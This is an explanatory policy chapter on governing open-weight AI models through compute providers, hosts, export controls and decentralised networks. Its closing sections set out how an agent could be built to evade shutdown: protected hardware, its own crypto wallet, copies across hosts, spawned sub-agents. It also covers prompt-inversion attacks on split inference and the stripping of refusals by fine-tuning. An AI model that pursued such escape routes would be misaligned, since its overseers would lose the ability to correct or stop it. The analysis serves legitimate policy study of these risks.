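Some opponents of controls on open models would welcome more enforcement by hosts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should abandon export controls that fail in their aims, and that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. By contrast, according to Lawfare, some proposals in Washington in 2026 would have made companies liable for hosting Chinese models at all. A host could comply with such a rule only by dropping the models, even for customers who use them for harmless tasks such as reading invoices, whereas it could comply with a rule against misuse by monitoring for misuse.

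### What a computing provider can see

A company that rents out servers knows less about what its customers do than an inference host does, because the customers install the software themselves. But without opening any files, it can still tell who pays, which chips they rent and for how long, and how much data moves in and out. Large training runs tend to stand out because they keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks.

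*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that computing providers use this position to secure the systems they house, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and enforce rules. For example, a provider might check that a customer's AI system has a required licence and refuse to run it otherwise, or shut down a system that was spreading from machine to machine.

Most proposals borrow "know your customer" checks from banking, where they help to prevent money laundering:

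- *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would apply the checks above a threshold of computing power. It suggests that technology companies might also have to keep records of their own internal use, which would otherwise escape a scheme aimed at cloud customers.
- The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners' largest AI training runs. The proposal had still not taken effect a year later.
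- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes furthest. Providers would log all use under a verified identity, report anything suspicious, and deny large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified. Regulators would inspect the logs.

The thresholds suit these proposals' main purpose, which is to identify who is training the most powerful new models. Misusing an existing model takes far less computing power. In the filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the simulated attack needed two chips for about 17 hours, and a copy of K3 runs on 24 chips. A threshold low enough to cover either would also cover universities, start-ups and film studios, and the provider would have to distinguish misuse from legitimate work without looking at customers' data.

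Criminals can also use somebody else's identity. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described how thieves were using stolen cloud credentials to run language models at the victims' expense, which it called "LLMjacking". An identity check at sign-up would not catch these thieves, because an honest customer opened the account.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has traditionally treated cloud computing as outside export controls. It took that view in a 2009 opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not lawfully import an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

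A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. It regulates rentals indirectly, through the supply of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such customers with that much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

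"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A data centre could stay below it and still give its Chinese customers enough chips to run 30 copies of K3. Morrison Foerster warns that linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit just by spreading the chips over several buildings.

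The rule requires data centres to identify their customers and those customers' owners, but only to enforce limits based on nationality and scale. It doesn't address someone in Ohio who rents two chips to commit fraud. It also doesn't stop an American host from offering a Chinese model to the public, which concerns Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick. They think the US government's success in spreading American chips around the world is helping Chinese models gain users.

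### How far export controls reach

Khawam argues that export controls on a published model need the right chokepoint. The published file is a poor one because American export rules generally exclude information that anyone can freely obtain. The November rule also withdrew a separate export classification for model weights, which had covered only unpublished weights. Advanced chips are a better chokepoint because they are scarce physical objects. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in data centres, according to Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half the cloud market.

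Congress could also regulate hubs and hosts through domestic law. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that the government test open models and ban those that fail. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users. He replies that people would still have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and American law can reach both. He argues that a ban would drive the model underground, as bans have done with stolen credit cards, and that most people would avoid it.

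This argument is persuasive for K3, because someone would have to distribute 1,400 gigabytes covertly and the user would need three servers. It is much less persuasive for a 14-gigabyte model that fits on a memory stick and runs on a laptop, since the user needs no company after one download. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control, but guns, unlike models, can't be copied for free. Controls at these chokepoints can therefore restrict only abilities that require a large model, and they will restrict fewer abilities if small models keep improving.

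Providers abroad make usage policies hard to enforce even for large models. MacCarthy concedes that the hard cases are facilities and customers outside American jurisdiction, and hopes for cooperation with China on narrow, shared dangers such as biological weapons. Until then, anyone can send requests to Moonshot's own service. Washington has some influence over a data centre in Brazil or Malaysia that wants the next generation of American chips, and the November rule requires licences for shipments to both countries. Washington has less influence over a Chinese company that uses Chinese chips or buys American ones outright. Tang and Tran (2026) note in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the American decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China helps Chinese AI companies, in the short term, make up for their shortage of computing power.

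According to an August 2026 essay in Just Security, export controls can gain time and protect some sensitive military technology, but they are unlikely to determine who leads in AI once developers on every continent are adapting open-weight models. Even if that is right, a delay can still help defenders.

### Privacy, power and displacement

Many people choose an open-weight model because they don't want a company watching. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses. Another essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy "the core of open access" by forcing developers to check their customers, and would do little about domestic misuse.

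Checks by computing providers would be less intrusive than checks by developers. People could still download models anonymously, and a clinic that rented a server to analyse patients' records would have to identify itself but not show anyone the records. But the provider would learn almost nothing about what its customers use the chips for. A fraudster can rent the same chips as a clinic for the same hours, so a regulator who wants to catch the fraudster this way will eventually ask to see the data being processed too.

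Enforcement through intermediaries also gives more power to a few large firms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own AI models, and a duty to refuse dangerous open models would let them decide which of their competitors' models count as dangerous. A government could also pressure three companies much more easily than thousands of users. Payment companies, which nobody elected to set rules for AI, have already pushed Civitai into changing its policy. Many people would approve of that change, but payment companies could put the same pressure on a hub that published something merely unpopular.

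Legislatures could write the grounds for refusal and let customers appeal to someone other than the company that refused them. Competition also protects customers, since someone wrongly refused by one host can try at least 15 others for DeepSeek's latest model, but a fraudster can do the same. A rule binding every host would remove that option for both. This is tolerable when the rule blocks help with a pathogen, but much harder to defend when it blocks answers to a disputed political question.

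Strict intermediaries may send the worst users to careless ones. This happened with some of the deepfake models that left Civitai, but not all of them moved elsewhere, and those that did weren't always moved to sites with weaker rules. Large models have fewer places to go. A person who re-uploads a small file can stay anonymous, but a host that runs K3 for paying customers needs racks of expensive chips, a building, a power supply and a way to take payment. Its suppliers can find it, and so can the police if they are willing to investigate.

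## Networks with no single operator

The companies that host large models are easy to find, but some projects try to avoid relying on them by running models across machines that many different people own.

### Three arrangements with one name

People use "decentralised" for at least three arrangements. In the simplest, many people each run their own copy of an open-weight model, and the copies are not connected. In split inference, several people's machines each hold part of one model and answer requests together. In joint training, people in different places train a new model together over the internet.

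| | Separate copies | Split inference | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse a request | The owner of the copy | Each participant, for the layers it holds | Nobody is making requests yet; whoever admits contributors can refuse them |
| Who can see it | The owner of the copy | The user, and other participants if they make an effort | Contributors see training data and updates, but not how people later use the model |
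| Who can stop the system | Each owner can stop one copy; nobody can stop them all | All the holders of any one part, acting together | Whoever runs the services the project depends on, or enough of the contributors |

Companies also call training "decentralised" when one developer trains a model across several of its own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training with no central point of control. Developers usually spread training out because it is hard to get five gigawatts of electricity in one place, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. If one company owned all the sites, it could still stop the run with one order.

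The same software can run a network with or without a single operator. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a program that pools the graphics chips of any number of machines, then runs a model on one of them, passes the request to another, or splits the model between several. If strangers own the machines, none of them controls the whole system, but if the invoice firm owns them all, it is just running its own model.

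### How several machines answer one request

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which takes the numbers produced by the layer below. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and a user and three strangers hold 20 each. In the arrangement that Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, describe, a request goes through these steps:

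1. The user's computer turns the prompt into numbers and runs them through the first 20 layers.
2. It sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the second participant, who runs the next 20 layers and passes the results on.
3. The fourth participant finishes the calculation and turns the result into one token of the reply.
4. The machines repeat the process for the next token.

The activations take up far less space than the weights, so an ordinary internet connection can carry them. Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* describes a volunteer network that runs models of up to 405 billion weights this way. It lists a top speed of six tokens a second for a model with 70 billion weights. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes nearly three minutes.

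The strangers who run the middle of the model never receive the prompt as text, but they can often work it out. Qu and colleagues tested an attacker who does the assigned calculation correctly but keeps a copy of the incoming activations. Because the model is public, the attacker can search for the words that would have produced those activations. From the last of four positions, the attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in one set of prompts, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. Adding random noise to the activations reduced the attack's recovery rate only to 79.5%. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) also reconstructed prompts, including most of a passage about filming a music video.

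A participant may therefore learn about the requests it helps to answer, so a user can't count on privacy. But the activations do not reveal the user's name or purpose. A participant that wanted to refuse requests for forged invoices would have to carry out this attack on every user, at its own expense. The last participant could filter requests more easily because it produces the words of the reply. If it refused, the user could look for another participant with the same layers.

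A model trained to refuse certain requests still refuses them when volunteers each run part of it, unless someone changes that behavior. Petals lets users apply their own fine-tuning to a model shared in this way. A user could presumably weaken the refusals without asking the volunteers.

### How people train a model together

In ordinary training, thousands of chips process different batches of text and combine their corrections to the weights after every batch. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, a model with 671 billion weights would take about 5,000 years to train.

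Developers have found three main ways to send less data. Each site can train alone for many steps before sharing the result. It can share only the largest changes, at lower precision. Or the sites can divide the model's layers between them, as in split inference, so that no site has to hold the whole model.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that combined the first two methods. Each site trained for 30 steps, then sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes. Each change took 14 bits (2 for its size and 12 for its position) instead of the usual 32, so each update was about 146 times smaller than if the site had sent every change in full. Because the sites shared changes only once every 30 steps, they sent roughly 4,400 times less data than if they had sent every change in full after every step. Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added it to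 later updates. The sites computed for 20 minutes at a time, then communicated for about 70 seconds.

These are the largest runs for which the projects have published results, plus Pluralis-8B, which used the third method. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for Pluralis-8B, and Lidin and colleagues report the rest.

| Model | Reported | Weights | Training tokens | Participants |
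|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites at once, all approved in advance |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved in advance; number not given |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 over the run, about 17 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributed machines over 40 days |

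"Participant" means something different in each of the last two rows. A Covenant site needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which few hobbyists own. Most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B had consumer graphics cards, and their owners connected and disconnected them hundreds of times. For the same computing power, the Pluralis system did 63% as much training as a conventional cluster would have.

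For now, joint training adds little to what people can already download. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a widely used knowledge test, slightly ahead of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B. Consilience scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing. Someone whose provider has refused a difficult request would do much better with an open-weight model from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

By a standard rule of thumb (six calculations per weight per token), training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest runs of this kind had used about a thousand times less computing than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Even a non-profit with a donation can train on a larger scale. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that uses 23 billion of its weights for each token and trains on 18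 trillion tokens, which requires about five times as many calculations as Covenant-72B. Open Athena controls that run, though anyone can watch it online.

The gap could close in about five and a half years if recent growth rates continue. Epoch AI found that the computing used in joint training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. It doubts that joint training will catch up this decade, because the projects would have to attract far more machines. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, had enough capacity at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre that could train a frontier model.

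### The rules these networks have

A project that accepts computing power from strangers needs rules, because one of them can ruin the model by sending bad updates. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), which describes another training network, lists the lack of effective incentives against sabotage as one of three basic problems with earlier designs.

Covenant-72B coordinated and rewarded its contributors through the Bittensor blockchain, a shared ledger, and scored their work with a program called a validator. The validator checked whether each site's update improved the model and whether it helped more with the text assigned to that site than with other text. A site that had copied someone else's work would fail the second test. The validator then chose up to 20 updates for each round. On average, 24 sites submitted an update and 17 had theirs accepted.

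All of this governs how people contribute to the model. Covenant AI published the finished weights under the Apache licence, so a fraudster can use them without dealing with the validator.

#### Who controlled Pluralis-8B

Contributors to the Pluralis-8B run had to be admitted by the Authorizer, a central program operated by the company Pluralis, although Avraham and colleagues call the run "permissionless". The Authorizer could require a fast enough connection, a minimum amount of memory and an unmodified copy of the software. It also identified each contributor, put newcomers in a queue and assigned them a part of the model to work on.

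Admitted contributors received a short-lived signed credential. Their machines showed these credentials to one another, so the Authorizer didn't have to approve every connection. Pluralis could remove someone by declining to renew their credential, and it could bar either a single machine or a person's whole identity. A machine also had to shut itself down if it failed two of its last three attempts to combine its weights with the others'.

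Pluralis kept the most important jobs for itself. It divided the model into seven stages and let contributors work only on the middle five. Only its own machines could average the contributors' weights. No contributor held the whole model, but Pluralis could evidently assemble it, since it regularly saved the stages to cloud storage and published benchmark scores during training. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and needed particular Pluralis machines. Pluralis could therefore have ended the run by switching those machines off, although Avraham and colleagues hope to remove the need for them.

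The rules they describe protect the training run from slow, faulty or hostile machines, but a contributor who planned to use the finished model for fraud would not have broken any of them.

#### A model that nobody can take away

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes a network that could also govern how its model is used. Long works at Pluralis and so has an interest in the idea. Contributors would own shares of the model in proportion to the computing they supplied, and could sell the right to use it. To keep those shares valuable, the network would prevent anyone from extracting the full weights. People could then use or modify the model only through the network, under rules its members had agreed on.

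If this worked, the network would have much of the control that a developer loses by publishing weights. Users couldn't remove the model's refusals on their own computers. But the members would need to agree on a usage policy and find a way to detect violations. They would also earn money from use, so forbidding a profitable task would reduce their income. Long concedes that members with more computing power would have more influence. A rich company or government might buy enough computing power to decide the rules.

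Participants could also cheat by claiming rewards for work they had not done. Long suggests that they put down a deposit, which they lose if a spot check finds a false result. Like attestation, these spot checks would not detect misuse.

### Agents designed to have no off switch

Long considers the "No-Off Problem" the most serious long-term risk of such networks. The operator of a closed model can withdraw it, but a model spread across many owners keeps running as long as enough of them stay connected. If the model earns them money, they have a reason to stay and others have a reason to join.

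During training, outsiders could join and deliberately submit bad updates, though they would lose their deposits. Long notes that this emergency measure would fail if the network became good at checking work, as its designers intend. It also wouldn't stop a finished model. Long suggests that the only option left then might be to physically disrupt the communications.

How a network divides its model affects how hard the network is to stop. If 70 machines each hold a full copy, someone would have to switch off all 70. If the model is split into seven parts and ten machines hold each part, switching off the ten that hold any one part stops the network until somebody loads that part onto another machine, which is easy when the weights are public.

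A designer can also try to put a single agent beyond anyone's control. The designer runs the agent in protected hardware, where the machine's owner can't read or alter it, and gives it the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Customers pay through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money automatically when conditions are met, and the agent uses its earnings to rent the machine. Neither the designer nor the machine's owner can then change the agent's instructions or take its money, but it still depends on customers for income and on the owner for the machine.

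| What the agent needs | Who could withdraw it | How the agent might cope |
|---|---|---|
| A machine | The owner, by cutting the power | Keep copies with several hosts |
| Evidence that its software is unaltered | The chip maker, by ceasing to vouch for the chip | Use another maker's chips |
| Money | Customers, or hosts that refuse its currency | Build up savings |
| An internet connection | The host or its internet provider | Connect through someone else |
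| A model | The provider, if the model is closed | Store an open-weight model |
| Outside services, such as banks and shops | Each service, for its own customers | Use services that don't check |

The owner of protected hardware can't look inside the machine but can still unplug it. The claim that no one person can switch the agent off is therefore false if the agent runs on one machine, but may be true if it has copies elsewhere. Stopping every copy can be hard because every host has to act. If five hosts each run a copy, and each host independently has a 90% chance of obeying a request to stop, the chance that all five obey is only 59%.

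Anyone trying to stop an agent also has to find it. Its host may see only an encrypted workload and regular payments, and an agent that sends scam emails may use too little computing power to stand out. An agent might also create further agents to do parts of its work, and stopping the first might require finding the others too. Chan and colleagues note that there is no established method for telling when an agent has created others.

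Banks and other outside services can still refuse to serve the agent without knowing where it is running, but an agent that trades only in cryptocurrency and publishes text needs them less.

The design also removes a protection for the agent's own users, because the designer couldn't correct the invoice agent if it started paying the wrong supplier. A designer who wants to protect an agent from a hostile government might do better to require several trusted people to agree before anyone can change it or shut it down.

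### Who gains from such networks today

Nobody seems to have published a count of the requests people send to split networks or to private copies, but computing power gives a rough idea of the networks' size. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest active training network, which produced Covenant-72B, had about one three-hundredth of the capacity of a frontier data centre. That figure covers training, but split inference probably also accounts for very little of the world's AI use, since commercial hosts serve the same open-weight models much faster. Private copies are probably more common, because small models run on ordinary laptops.

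Supporters care more about who can interfere than about speed. Techdirt's Mike Masnick wrote in August 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was right to warn against concentrating AI in a few hands, but doubted that Zuckerberg was the person to prevent it. Long argues that most users of the leading models live outside the countries that regulate those models, so they had no part in choosing the rules that apply to them. Smaller countries could contribute computing power to a shared model and gain a say in its design. Members would also know what data went into the model, which customers of a closed model usually don't.

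Resistance to censorship is a strong reason to spread a model over many owners, because a government then has no single company to pressure. Qu and colleagues mention a start-up, Nesa, that combines split inference with a blockchain for this purpose. But a government can volunteer its own machine and reconstruct the prompts that pass through it. A dissident may be safer running a weaker model on a laptop, because the prompts then never leave the laptop.

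The argument against these networks is that they protect fraudsters as well as dissidents. Victims have no company to complain to, and courts have no single party they can order to stop. Joint training could also weaken laws aimed at developers, because many proposals for regulating AI assume that a few companies train the most capable models in large, visible data centres. Epoch AI expects joint training to remain behind the frontier, but not very far, which would limit how strictly governments could control models by monitoring data centres alone.
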